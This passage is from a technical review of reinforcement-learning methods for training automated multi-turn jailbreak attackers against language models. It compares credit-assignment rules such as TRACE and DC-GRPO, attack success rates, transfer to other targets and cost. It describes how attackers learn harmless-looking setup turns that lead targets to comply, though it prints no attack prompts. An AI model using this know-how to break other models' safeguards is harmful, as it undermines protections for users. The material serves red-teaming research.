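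This makes TROJail's 14-point lead over MTSA even harder to attribute to the horizon. If changing the algorithm and its use of scores can produce a 49-point gap at a fixed horizon, it could easily produce a 14-point gap. The horizon may still have contributed, but comparing GRPO with DPO can't show how much.

### Comparing SEMA with adaptive attackers

SEMA also beat every adaptive attack in its comparison, but the test put those attacks at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues ran most of the interactive attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, then replayed the attacker's messages against each test target. The replayed messages were adapted to GPT-4.1-mini's replies and could not change in response to the target's.

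Even against GPT-4.1-mini, where the original conversations should have been a good guide, Crescendo succeeded on 48.5% of AdvBench goals and SEMA on 83.3%, so replaying probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the target's replies can vary between runs, so this test also measures a recorded attack rather than a live one.

Such choices can greatly change the results. On HarmBench against Llama-3.1-8B, with the same classifier as judge, X-Teaming succeeded on 77.0% of goals in Xiong and colleagues' tests but only 22.0% in Feng and colleagues' tests. Xiong and colleagues allowed three attempts, while Feng and colleagues allowed one and replayed messages that X-Teaming had written while talking to GPT-4o. The two papers also used slightly different sets of goals, so it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

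Stopping at the first apparent success can inflate results further, because an attack that checks every reply has several chances to benefit from a judge's mistake. When Feng and colleagues ran the same judge again on X-Teaming's successful attacks, 15.1% no longer counted as successes. Scoring only a predetermined final reply avoids this problem, although it can miss a real success earlier in the conversation.

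Because that scoring rule gives no extra reward for an early success or a shorter conversation, SEMA's attacker tends to use every turn it has, even when the target has already complied. In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter attacker, success peaked with a limit of seven messages and fell with a limit of ten. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't reliably write good ten-message plans. The total length of the plans also peaked at seven, so the gains from allowing more turns may have come partly from longer text.

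### Planning without reacting, and reacting without planning

SEMA shows that an attacker can learn to prepare for a later message without learning to respond to the target. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker that responds to the target but doesn't learn to prepare for later messages. The attacker reads every reply and trains with GRPO, but each turn is a separate training example, rewarded only for the reply it draws. A message that draws a refusal earns almost nothing, even if the conversation later succeeds. The paper describes this as proper credit assignment. That is true for finding the best next message, but for setup messages the method has the same flaw as HARM's selection rule, despite the newer algorithm.

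TROJail combines the two abilities, but it isn't clear how much reacting to replies helped. In a later comparison by Park and colleagues, SEMA averaged 86.58% and TROJail 86.23%. The two attackers differ in several other ways, so reacting might have helped TROJail while another difference lowered its score. Still, an attacker can evidently do well against these targets without reading their replies.

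SEMA's transfer results support the same conclusion. Of the AdvBench plans that worked against Qwen2.5-3B, 92.6% also worked against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 83.3% of SEMA's plans overall. The successful plans probably include many for easier goals, which would raise the 92.6% figure. But if these plans had depended on the exact wording of Qwen's replies, far fewer should have worked against GPT-4.1-mini.

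Fixed plans may have less of an advantage against targets that resist more often. On GPT-oss-20B, the most secure model in SEMA's tests, SEMA's attacker succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench goals and Crescendo on 21.2%. On HarmBench, under the same strict judge, each succeeded on 15.1%, even though Crescendo's messages were recorded in conversations with another model. *Not All Turns Matter* objects more generally that SEMA's approach reduces drift but also reduces flexibility.

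An attacker can also plan first and revise the plan as the conversation develops. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) calls this "plan-then-interact" and distinguishes it from both fixed plans and ordinary turn-by-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that adaptive attackers can also differ in how they use feedback. One might use a judge's score only to decide when to stop, while another uses it to choose the next message. Feng and colleagues left an adaptive version of SEMA to future work and proposed penalising unnecessary turns so that it would learn to stop once the target had complied.

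## Dividing credit among the turns, 2025 to 2026

A final-reply reward gives setup turns credit for the success they lead to, but it gives every other turn in the conversation the same credit. Two methods from 2026 try to estimate what each turn contributed. TRACE deletes a turn and checks whether the attack still works. DC-GRPO compares what happened from a turn onward with other conversations about the same goal. The DC-GRPO experiments also include the control that earlier comparisons lacked, an attacker trained in the same way but rewarded only for immediate replies.

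### Lessons from ordinary agents

Researchers who train search and coding agents had already encountered this problem. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers a family of methods that score an agent's individual turns. Wei and colleagues compared their three reward formulations, all using GRPO, on an agent with two turns, one to search Wikipedia and one to answer a question.

| Reward | Exactly correct answers (%) |
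|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 |
| Search and answer scores merged into one total | 33.5 |
| Separate scores for each turn | 50.1 |

By the end of training, the agent rewarded only for its final answer made no successful searches, although the untrained model had sometimes made one. The other two versions used the same kinds of scores, so the gap between 33.5% and 50.1% comes mostly from how training assigned those scores to the turns.

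In the best version, the advantage for turn $k$ of $K$ is

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^{I}_l + \alpha^{K-k}A^{O}.$$

Here $A^I_l$ compares the score at turn $l$ with alternatives sampled from the same point in the conversation, $A^O$ compares the final results, and $\alpha$ sets how much later turns count. Sampling alternatives at every point quickly takes a lot of compute. With groups of eight, a five-turn conversation would need $8^4 = 4{,}096$ versions of every task.

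PPO avoids that growth because its critic predicts the eventual reward from each point. In a PPO experiment on seven question-answering datasets, the average score was 0.432 with final rewards only, 0.429 with merged rewards and 0.447 with separate ones. These differences are much smaller, perhaps because the critic already spreads credit across turns. Wei and colleagues took the merged result from an earlier paper.

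They also tried treating each turn as a separate training example, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* does for its attacker. When each turn had its own reward, the average score fell to 0.293. The agent often did well on the intermediate rewards and then gave the wrong answer, which is what short-sighted training would produce. But splitting up the turns also lowered the score, to 0.335, when every turn received the final reward, so short-sightedness explains only part of the drop.

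In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives test results, and revises the kernel over several turns. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation.

The first scheme, greedy credit, gave each turn only its own kernel's score, so it failed to reward flawed early kernels that led to fast ones later. The second gave every turn the best score in the whole trajectory, which ignored individual contributions and used samples inefficiently. The final scheme gave each turn its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns.

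Their ablation compared summing the later scores with taking only the best one, at discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8. The model trained on the sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ improved most over eight turns, despite a weaker first turn. Its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on single turns. When both models had only one turn per attempt, the single-turn model was slightly ahead, at 0.70 against 0.65.

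A discount factor of 0.4 is below the 0.5 needed for the setup path in the two-path example, so an attacker trained with it would learn to open directly. A reward three turns away would count for 6% of its value. The low discount factor probably suits kernels because a broken kernel is often one small fix away from working, whereas a conversation attack may need several setup turns.

Using the best discounted score instead of the sum may suit attackers better. At $\gamma = 0.4$, it would favour the setup opening by 0.32 to 0.30. It also more closely matches ASR@k, which counts a conversation as a success if any reply succeeds, and it removes the incentive to collect several mildly harmful replies. Neither TRACE nor DC-GRPO uses it.

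### Deleting a turn to see what changes

*Not All Turns Matter* introduced TRACE in May 2026. After a successful conversation, TRACE replaces one earlier exchange with a note that a round is missing. It then sends the attacker's last message again and scores the target's new reply. The deleted turn was critical if the new reply is no longer harmful, and redundant if it still is.

By this test, 47.1% of the earlier turns in successful conversations were critical and 52.9% were redundant. A uniform reward would therefore give about half of its credit for earlier turns to turns that were apparently unnecessary for the attack. Deleting a turn from a failed conversation made the final reply harmful in only 5.9% of cases.

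For training, TRACE uses the size of the drop in the judge's score. If $y_T$ is the original final reply and $y_T^{(-t)}$ is the reply without turn $t$, the turn's raw credit is

$$c_t = r(x,y_T) - r\big(x,y_T^{(-t)}\big).$$

TRACE standardises these values within the conversation to get $z_t$, then multiplies the conversation's GRPO advantage by

$$m_t = 0.6 + 0.4\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}.$$

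The last turn always has a multiplier of 1, and the earlier multipliers average 1, so the rule moves credit between turns without changing the total.

Suppose the setup path in the two-path example has a pointless turn between the setup message and the follow-up. Deleting the setup turn lowers the final score from 0.8 to 0, while deleting the pointless turn changes nothing. The standardised values are +1 and −1, which give multipliers of about 1.30 and 0.70. Training still reinforces the pointless message, but only about half as strongly as the setup message.

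The standardisation can also exaggerate small differences. With only two earlier turns, the values are +1 and −1 however little the two score drops differ. If one turn is useless, the other would therefore get the same extra credit whether deleting it lowers the score by 0.02 or ruins the attack.

### Two turns that can replace each other

A more serious problem arises when two setup turns have the same effect. Suppose either of two setup messages is enough to make the final request succeed with a score of 0.8. Deleting only one of them leaves the score at 0.8, so TRACE gives both a raw credit of zero and would label both redundant, although deleting them together would reduce the score to 0.

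If the two setup turns are the only earlier turns, they share the credit equally, which limits the damage. But suppose deleting a third earlier turn lowers the final score from 0.8 to 0.7. Its multiplier rises to about 1.57 while each setup turn's falls to 0.72, so the least important turn gets more than twice the credit of either turn that made the attack possible.

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result, would handle the first case better. It averages a turn's contribution over every order in which the turns could be added, so two interchangeable setup turns worth 0.8 together would get 0.4 each. Computing it requires testing many combinations of turns. Deleting pairs as well as single turns, as Belaire and colleagues do with words in a message, would also be an improvement and take less computation, but it would still miss three turns that can all replace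 one another.

TRACE acknowledges that deletion measures credit only approximately and that the turns interact strongly. The 52.9% figure may therefore overstate how many turns contribute nothing. It could also understate the number, because the attacker wrote its last message with the deleted turn in view, and that message may fail only because it refers to something that is no longer there.

When a failure builds up gradually, deleting one step at a time can make every step look unimportant. If ten small steps each move the target slightly and any nine would be enough, the failure still happens whichever step is deleted.

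### Assigning blame for failures

For failed conversations, TRACE compares the attacker's messages with those in earlier successes. Its developers first train an ordinary GRPO attacker against the target and record how often its successful conversations contain safe, borderline or unsafe messages at each turn. If $q_\ell$ is the share of successful messages with label $\ell$ at that turn, a failed message with that label gets a penalty of

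$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j q_j^2 - q_\ell\Big).$$

Against Qwen2.5-7B, 78% of the opening messages in successful conversations were safe, 8% were borderline and 14% were unsafe. The squares of these shares sum to about 0.63, so a safe opening gets no penalty and an unsafe one gets a penalty of about 0.49. A second penalty applies to messages that stray unusually far from the goal. The two penalties determine which turns are assigned more of the blame for a failure.

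The rule protects harmless-looking openings even when the rest of the conversation goes badly, which a uniform penalty would not do. But it also ties the attacker to strategies that plain GRPO has already found. The rule could steer training away from weaknesses in the target that only an unusual sequence of messages would expose.

TRACE's last component is a small penalty on any turn that draws a refusal. Training doesn't pass this penalty back to earlier turns, so it works like immediate credit.

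The table shows average ASR@1 over three benchmarks and three targets: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Training method | Average ASR@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| No attacker training | 29.01 |
| Plain GRPO | 72.37 |
| With deletion credit for successes | 77.45 |
| With penalties for failures as well | 81.58 |
| With the refusal penalty as well | 84.96 |

Plain GRPO already rewards the outcome of the whole conversation, so the 12.6-point gain over it is evidence for dividing credit more finely and doesn't measure the effect of a longer horizon. Deletion accounts for only 5.1 of those points. The published confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, which was wide for DialTree, so some of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

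### Reruns of Siren and TROJail

*Not All Turns Matter* also reran two earlier attackers, TROJail and Siren, and the results weaken the case for TROJail's design. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, TROJail led Siren by 39 points at ASR@3. In the reruns, which used ASR@1 and a partly different set of targets, it led by only 5 points, 69.97% to 64.75%. With GPT-4o as the judge, Siren led 67.41% to 62.41%.

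These results show how much a ranking can depend on the version of each attacker, the number of attempts and the judge. They don't show that short horizons work as well as long ones, because Siren's attacker was a released model with 7 billion parameters, while TROJail's was a reproduction with 3 billion, and Siren gives setup turns full credit anyway.

Plain GRPO's 72.37% is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, because TROJail scored 2.4 points lower here, although its process rewards improved on plain GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' tests. TROJail did better than plain GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B (69.8% to 65.1%) but worse on Llama-3.1-8B (61.4% to 71.9%). The two attackers came from different code and trained for different numbers of steps, and these differences can evidently matter as much as the credit rule.

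The paper's claimed relative improvement of roughly 25% is based on comparing TROJail with a version of TRACE trained against two targets. The single-target version of TRACE improved success by about 17% over plain GRPO in the same code.

### Splitting credit into immediate and future parts

Park and colleagues take a simpler approach in DC-GRPO, short for decomposed credit GRPO. They don't delete anything or ask the target for extra replies. They start from the recursive form of the return, $R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma R_{i,t+1}$, for conversation $i$ at turn $t$. Averaging over a group of conversations about the same goal gives

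$$\mu^R_t = \mu^r_t + \gamma\mu^R_{t+1},$$

where $\mu^r_t$ is the group's mean immediate score and $\mu^R_t$ is its mean return from turn $t$ onward. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t = (r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t) + \gamma\,(R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1}).$$

The first term on the right measures how the immediate reply compares with the group's replies at the same turn. The second compares everything that follows. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives the immediate credit $I$ and the future credit $F$:

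$$I_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t}{\sigma^r_t}, \qquad F_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_{t+1}}.$$

Park and colleagues combine the two in either of two ways. The static rule uses a fixed weight $\alpha$:

$$A^{\text{static}}_{i,t} = I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}.$$

The dynamic rule standardises the whole remaining return, which is the same as letting the spread of scores in the group set the weights:

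$$A^{\text{dynamic}}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t}{\sigma^R_t} = \frac{\sigma^r_t}{\sigma^R_t}I_{i,t} + \gamma\frac{\sigma^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_t}F_{i,t}.$$

At the last turn there is no future credit, so both rules use only the immediate score.

Suppose a group contains four conversations from the two-path example, two on each path, with $\gamma = 1$. The opening messages score 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.15, so the setup turn's immediate credit is −1. The second replies score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, so the setup turn's future credit is +1. The total returns are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, with standard deviation 0.15. The dynamic weights are $0.15/0.15 = 1$ for the immediate credit and $0.3/0.15 = 2$ for the future credit.

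| Credit rule | Calculation | Credit for the setup turn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate only (α = 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Static, half weight (α = 0.5) | −1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Static, equal weights (α = 1) | −1 + 1 | 0 |
| Dynamic | −1 + 2 | +1 |

Only the dynamic rule makes the setup message more likely. The static rule standardises the two parts separately, which discards the sizes of the setup path's immediate loss (0.3) and later gain (0.6). It would give the same zero if the later gain were only 0.01. The tie would occur with any number of conversations on each path, but it relies on the group having only two distinct outcomes, and real groups usually have more.

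### Earlier rewards and unequal positions

DC-GRPO also removes a source of noise from ordinary GRPO. Suppose conversation A scores 0.8 and then 0.1, while conversation B scores 0 and then 0.3. If GRPO rewards the sum of scores, every message in A gets +1 credit and every message in B gets −1. This reinforces A's second message for a success that happened before the attacker wrote it. DC-GRPO bases the credit for each second message only on the score that followed it, so A's second message gets −1 and B's gets +1.

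Most of this error would average out over many conversations, since a later message can't affect an earlier score. Removing it mainly makes training less noisy, as DialTree's sibling comparisons do, and doesn't make the attacker more far-sighted.

DC-GRPO still has a different kind of noise because it compares conversations at the same turn even if they have already gone in very different directions. In the two-path example, a poor follow-up that scored 0.5 after the setup turn would still beat the 0.2 on the direct path, so it would usually get positive credit for progress that the setup turn had made.

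Newer methods for ordinary agents deal with this by estimating how good each position is. When a turn seems to have reduced the chance of success, *TreeHCA* (2026) returns to the point before it and samples new continuations. *VETTA* (2026) trains a critic that estimates the value of both whole responses and their individual tokens. Another option is to compare conversations that reach the same state, but Park and colleagues argue that open-ended conversations rarely do.

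### The effect of future credit

Setting $\alpha = 0$ in the static rule produces the greedy attacker missing from the DialTree and TROJail experiments. It holds the same five-turn conversations and trains online with the same model, judge, goals and settings, but each message gets credit only for the immediate reply. This makes it the cleanest available test of the reward horizon.

Park and colleagues trained each version against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on that target and four others. The table shows ASR@3 in percent, averaged over three benchmarks.

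| Target | Immediate only | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target) | 90.58 | 95.91 | 97.26 | 97.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.8 | 29.1 | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| Average of the four other targets | 73.11 | 79.70 | 78.94 | 77.34 |

Giving future credit equal weight raised the success rate from 90.58% to 97.26% on the training target and raised the average on the other targets from 73.11% to 78.94%. Results on those other targets varied widely. Success rose by 23 points on Gemma but fell by 7 points on GPT-OSS-20B. It rose by 3 to 5 points on Qwen and Mistral, where the greedy attacker already succeeded on at least 94% of goals.

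TROJail's process rewards also helped most against Gemma. Gemma may simply be the most informative target in these tests, since it is hard enough to leave room for improvement but not so hard that an attacker trained on Llama usually fails.

Larger updates probably don't explain the gain. Adding a second credit term can enlarge the advantages and so speed up learning. But the dynamic rule keeps the advantages on the same scale as immediate credit alone, and it did just as well on the training target.

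The test may understate the value of planning, because all the attackers started with written instructions that favoured a staged approach. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removed the training signal for setup turns but not the attacker's initial tendency to use them. ASR@3 also favours a greedy attacker, which can succeed on any of five turns in any of three conversations.

Surprisingly, $\alpha = 0.5$ did almost as well as $\alpha = 1$. In the two-path example, neither setting reinforces the setup turn, and $\alpha = 0.5$ discourages it. That example may be unusual because the attacker must give up an immediate gain. If every opening in a group scores 0, immediate credit can't distinguish between them, and even a small weight on future credit will favour the ones that lead to higher scores later. Much of the measured benefit may come from choosing well among harmless-looking openings, with the attacker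 rarely having to give up an early score.

### How strong the greedy attacker was

The immediate-only attacker averaged 88.6% on the four targets in Park and colleagues' main comparison, which leaves out GPT-OSS-20B. That is about 2 points above SEMA and TROJail, which both trained on the outcome of whole conversations. An attacker therefore does not need a long horizon to beat earlier long-horizon attackers.

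The attacker model is part of the reason. Park and colleagues used a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, while SEMA and TROJail used an older one with 3 billion. When Park and colleagues trained DC-GRPO with the older model, its average fell from 98.26% to 89.1% with dynamic weights, and from 97.88% to 92.9% with static ones. These drops of 5 to 9 points are about as large as the 9-point drop from removing future credit with the newer model.

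This reduces the dynamic version's lead over SEMA from nearly 12 points to less than 3. The lead over TROJail is in one respect more impressive than it looks, because TROJail trained a separate attacker for each target, while DC-GRPO trained only against Llama and its attacker had to transfer to the other three targets.

The results also depend on how successes are counted. When only the last reply of a single conversation counted, which is closer to what SEMA trains for, DC-GRPO with dynamic weights succeeded 71.42% of the time on Llama and SEMA 71.12%. DC-GRPO kept a clear lead on other targets, including GPT-OSS-20B, where it succeeded 57.24% of the time and SEMA 43.94%.

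### Final-reply credit with one attempt or three

Park and colleagues also trained an attacker by giving every turn the same credit, based only on the final reply. In the table, "others" means Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

| Credit rule | ASR@1, training target (%) | ASR@1, others (%) | ASR@3, training target (%) | ASR@3, others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 84.06 | 84.24 | 97.24 | 95.47 |
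| Static, α = 1 | 87.41 | 87.51 | 98.57 | 96.67 |
| Dynamic | 87.82 | 88.66 | 96.84 | 96.64 |

When attackers had one attempt, giving each turn separate credit raised their success rate by 3 to 4 points. With three attempts, the advantage shrank to about 1 point, and final-reply credit slightly outperformed the dynamic rule on the training target. Extra attempts hide differences in reliability. If every goal had the same chance of success in each conversation, attackers with single-attempt success rates of 84% and 88% would both exceed 99% after three attempts.

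Most of the single-attempt gain on other targets again came from Gemma, where attempts succeeded 67.6% of the time with final-reply credit, 75.3% with static credit and 81.7% with dynamic credit. On Qwen and Mistral, the three rules were within 2 points of one another. Results for the same rule differ by 1 to 2 points between this experiment and the previous one, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

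A rough comparison of the two experiments suggests that looking beyond the next reply matters more than dividing credit carefully. At ASR@3, the immediate-only attacker averaged 87.9% on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Final-reply credit, the crudest way of dividing credit, averaged 95.5%, about 8 points higher, and more careful division added only about 1 more point. TRACE's larger gains over uniform credit, measured at ASR@1, suggest that finer credit can help more when each goal gets one attempt, although TRACE also uses information from a preliminary training run.

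### The hardest transfer target

On GPT-OSS-20B, immediate-only credit averaged 28.8%, about the same as $\alpha = 0.5$. Equal and dynamic weights, the two best rules on Llama, did worst here, averaging 21.5% and 14.2%.

One possible reason is that the value of a setup turn depends on how the target responds to it. An attacker that learns long setups against Llama may be learning how to lead Llama in particular, and a more resistant model may refuse before the setup works. *Not All Turns Matter* provides some support for this. Its attackers could recover from an early refusal by Qwen2.5-7B but rarely from one by GPT-OSS-20B.

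But immediate signals don't always transfer better. Adding TRACE's refusal penalty to an attacker trained on Qwen raised its success on Qwen from 88.5% to 92.1% but lowered its success on GPT-OSS-20B from 66.2% to 41.4%. Transfer may depend on how closely the attacker has adapted to its training target, whether the signal it learned from was immediate or long-horizon.

When trained directly against GPT-OSS-20B, Park and colleagues' dynamic attacker reached 91.23% at ASR@3 and their static attacker reached 87.99%. Both exceeded 94% when the learning rate fell more slowly. A tester with only the Llama-trained dynamic attacker would have found GPT-OSS-20B largely resistant, even though the same method could break it on most goals when trained against it. Park and colleagues did not train an immediate-only attacker against GPT-OSS-20B, so it remains unclear how much future credit helps when the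 training target is hard to break.

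## What a longer horizon costs, and what repeated short attempts achieve

Crediting an attacker's messages for later scores adds almost no expense by itself. When Park and colleagues compared immediate-only and far-sighted attackers, both held the same number of five-turn conversations and differed only in the calculations done afterwards. The main expense is holding whole conversations, plus any extra sampling that a method uses to work out which turns mattered. A tester could spend the same money on many short attempts, and some researchers argue that multi-turn attacks succeed largely because they amount to repeated short attempts.

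### Target replies per training goal

Suppose a developer trains an attacker with ten five-turn conversations per goal, so the target writes 50 replies for each goal. Most other methods need the same number, but they differ in how often the attacker writes and how many replies the judge scores.

| Method | Target replies | Attacker outputs | Judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn sampling, ten candidates per turn | 50 | 50 | 50 |
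| Ten conversations, scoring every reply | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten conversations, scoring only the last reply | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten open-loop plans, scoring only the last reply | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten conversations with turn removal | 50–90 | 50 | 50–90 |

SEMA's 28 open-loop plans of up to seven messages need up to 196 target replies per goal.

The last row includes TRACE's deletion test, which adds one call for each turn before the last in a successful conversation, so a five-turn success adds four calls. If five of the ten conversations succeed on their fifth turn, the total is 50 + 5 × 4 = 70 calls, and if all ten do, it is 90.

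The actual overhead is much smaller, because conversations end at the first success and TRACE skips the deletions when a success took fewer than three turns. A success on turn three takes five calls (three for the conversation and two for the deletions), the same as a five-turn failure. TRACE averaged 3.16 target calls per conversation in training against GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 3.08 for plain GRPO, according to *Not All Turns Matter*.

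Trees can even require fewer target calls than separate conversations, because their paths share opening turns. In the small version of DialTree from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, each branch splits in two, so a full five-turn tree takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 target replies and yields 32 paths. Thirty-two separate five-turn conversations would take 160 replies. Plain GRPO had the same settings in that comparison, so the tree's lead of nearly 9 points probably didn't come from extra target calls.

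In the main version, which has four messages per branch, a full tree takes 340 replies if the algorithm applies its limit of 32 branches after the target answers, or 116 if it applies the limit first. Its further gain over the small version therefore came with roughly two to five times as many calls per goal, as well as more training goals.

### Training time and hardware

Park and colleagues' dynamic attacker took 10 hours and 47 minutes to train for 260 steps, and their static attacker took about two minutes longer. An average step took 149 seconds, including 88 to generate the conversations and 43 to update the attacker's weights. Calculating the advantages took 0.003 seconds, so removing future credit would save no noticeable time.

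The table compares three training runs. I found no stated hardware for one and no stated duration for another, so those cells are empty.

| Method | Hardware | Training time | Target calls in training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-GRPO | – | 10 h 47 min | 52,000 |
| TRACE | Four Nvidia A100 GPUs | About 4 h | 13,000 |
| DialTree | Eight Nvidia A100 GPUs | – | Up to 580,000–1,700,000 |

The call counts are calculated from the published settings. The DC-GRPO count assumes two passes over all 520 AdvBench goals, with ten five-turn conversations per goal in each pass. The TRACE count is 4,160 conversations multiplied by an average of 3.16 calls per conversation. The DialTree count assumes that all 5,000 training trees grew to full size, though successes and pruning would have kept some smaller. DialTree's target model had only 1 billion parameters, so each call to it needed much less computation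 than a call to the 8-billion-parameter model in DC-GRPO's training.

TRACE's deletions lengthened each training step by only 2.4%. Adding its penalties for failed conversations raised the increase to 13.2%, largely because the attacker learned to hold longer conversations. The four-hour figure appears to exclude TRACE's preliminary GRPO run against each target.

### The cost of each later test

A developer trains the attacker once, but every test requires additional calls to the target. DialTree sent an average of 2.79 messages per test goal across ten targets. PAIR and TAP, which prompt an untrained model to keep rewriting a single message, sent around 40. PAIR succeeded on 39% of goals and TAP on 44%, compared with 85% for DialTree.

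That saves about 37 calls per goal. DialTree would need about 16,000 test goals to save as many calls as its training used, even at the lower estimate of 580,000. But a call to a small local model costs far less than a call to a commercial one, so the training could pay for itself after far fewer goals.

The number of targets one attacker can test also matters. The TRACE attacker trained only against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 91% of single attempts on that model but only 42% on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A version trained against those two models, but not Qwen, reached 90% on Qwen. Park and colleagues reused an attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B on GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it succeeded on more than 98% of goals within three attempts. A developer may therefore save money by paying for harder or more varied training targets.

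### The repeated-attempts objection

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker five chances to draw a harmful reply, so comparing it with one single-turn prompt mixes the benefit of context with the benefit of trying again. Yang, Lee and colleagues make this point in *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). *Not All Turns Matter* summarises their argument as saying that multi-turn attacks that make direct requests often do little better than repeated single-turn sampling, and that scoring conversations can add judge errors.

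Retries can produce surprisingly large gains. The attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 35% of the time with a single turn and 86% of the time with five. Its developers credit gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. But if the 35% is the success rate of one attempt, and every goal is equally hard, five independent attempts would succeed

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 = 88\%$$

of the time. Repetition alone could then explain the whole gap.

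Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attacker that gets 15 harmless replies has a 37% chance of at least one false success. The chance is the same for three five-turn conversations as for 15 separate prompts, so a fair comparison has to score the same number of replies on each side.

The objection is strongest against attackers that keep rephrasing one request, which per-turn training tends to produce. It is weaker against attacks that use setup turns. In Russinovich and colleagues' experiment, the same last message succeeded far more often when it followed a harmless opening, even though the number of requests for the harmful content didn't change. TRACE's deletion test gives similar evidence, since removing one earlier turn made about half of the successful final replies harmless. The target's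 sampling temperature was 0, so randomness in its replies probably doesn't explain this result.

### Where retries stop helping

The TRACE experiments roughly test the objection by adjusting the single-prompt methods to make about as many target calls as the five-turn attackers. The table shows average success rates over three benchmarks, in percent. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, while the other two columns show a 3-billion-parameter attacker before and after training.

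| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Untrained conversation | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 | 71.2 | 43.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 47.5 | 23.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 81.3 |

The results on Qwen and Llama support the objection, since holding a conversation gave the untrained attacker no clear advantage and AutoDAN-Turbo's separate prompts did much better. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, both single-prompt methods nearly always failed, while the smaller untrained attacker succeeded about a fifth of the time. Training raised the success rate far more than the conversation format did on all three targets.

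More retries might not have helped the single-prompt methods much. With up to five calls, PAIR succeeded on 27.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, according to a strict GPT-4o judge. In DialTree's tests on the same target, with a similar judge and around 40 calls, PAIR succeeded on 40.5%. If each block of five calls had been an independent attempt with a 27% chance of success, 40 calls would have reached 92%. The two experiments may have used different attacker models and slightly different goals, but the gap between 40.5% and 92% is large, and PAIR seems unable to achieve some goals however often it tries.

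*MultiBreak* (2026) offers another reply to the objection. It compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful requests, with one attempt each, and found that the multi-turn attacks exposed more failures, including in the categories where single-turn attacks had done worst. But one attempt at a six-turn conversation uses six target calls, so the two kinds of attack didn't have equal budgets. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores will also exaggerate the gain, since some of those scores were probably low by chance.

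Extra search also inflates the results of some multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* compares prompted attackers under their original budgets, which allow up to 50 interactions with the target, and under a common limit of ten. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming beat Crescendo by 87.9% to 74.2% under the original budgets, but Crescendo led by 79.3% to 71.7% under the common limit. Crescendo's results changed little on any of the four targets, which suggests that it didn't rely on many retries.

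The same benchmark shows how much a measured success rate can depend on the judge. FITD, a gradual-escalation attack, succeeded on 86.8% of goals against GPT-4o according to its own judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

Repeated sampling can also replace some deliberate planning. In the benchmark, when Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message generators used the same rules for retrying and refining messages, repeated runs of Crescendo's one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's pool of strategies. Every run was still a full conversation, so this is evidence about the value of varied strategies and doesn't show that single prompts would have worked as well.

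### What ASR@k can hide

Extra attempts help unreliable attackers most, as these HarmBench success rates from the TRACE experiments show, in percent:

| Attacker | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, three attempts | Llama, one attempt | Llama, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 76.1 | 23.1 | 40.9 |
| TROJail | 77.4 | 91.8 | 63.9 | 83.7 |
| TRACE | 87.8 | 98.1 | 79.7 | 92.5 |

On Qwen, three conversations with the untrained attacker did almost as well as one with TROJail, so a tester who only wanted to know which goals could succeed might reasonably skip the training. On Llama, three conversations with the untrained attacker still fell 23 points short of one with TROJail.

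TRACE's lead over TROJail on Llama also fell, from 16 points with one attempt to 9 with three. As $k$ grows, ASR@k increasingly measures which goals an attacker can ever achieve rather than how reliably it achieves them.

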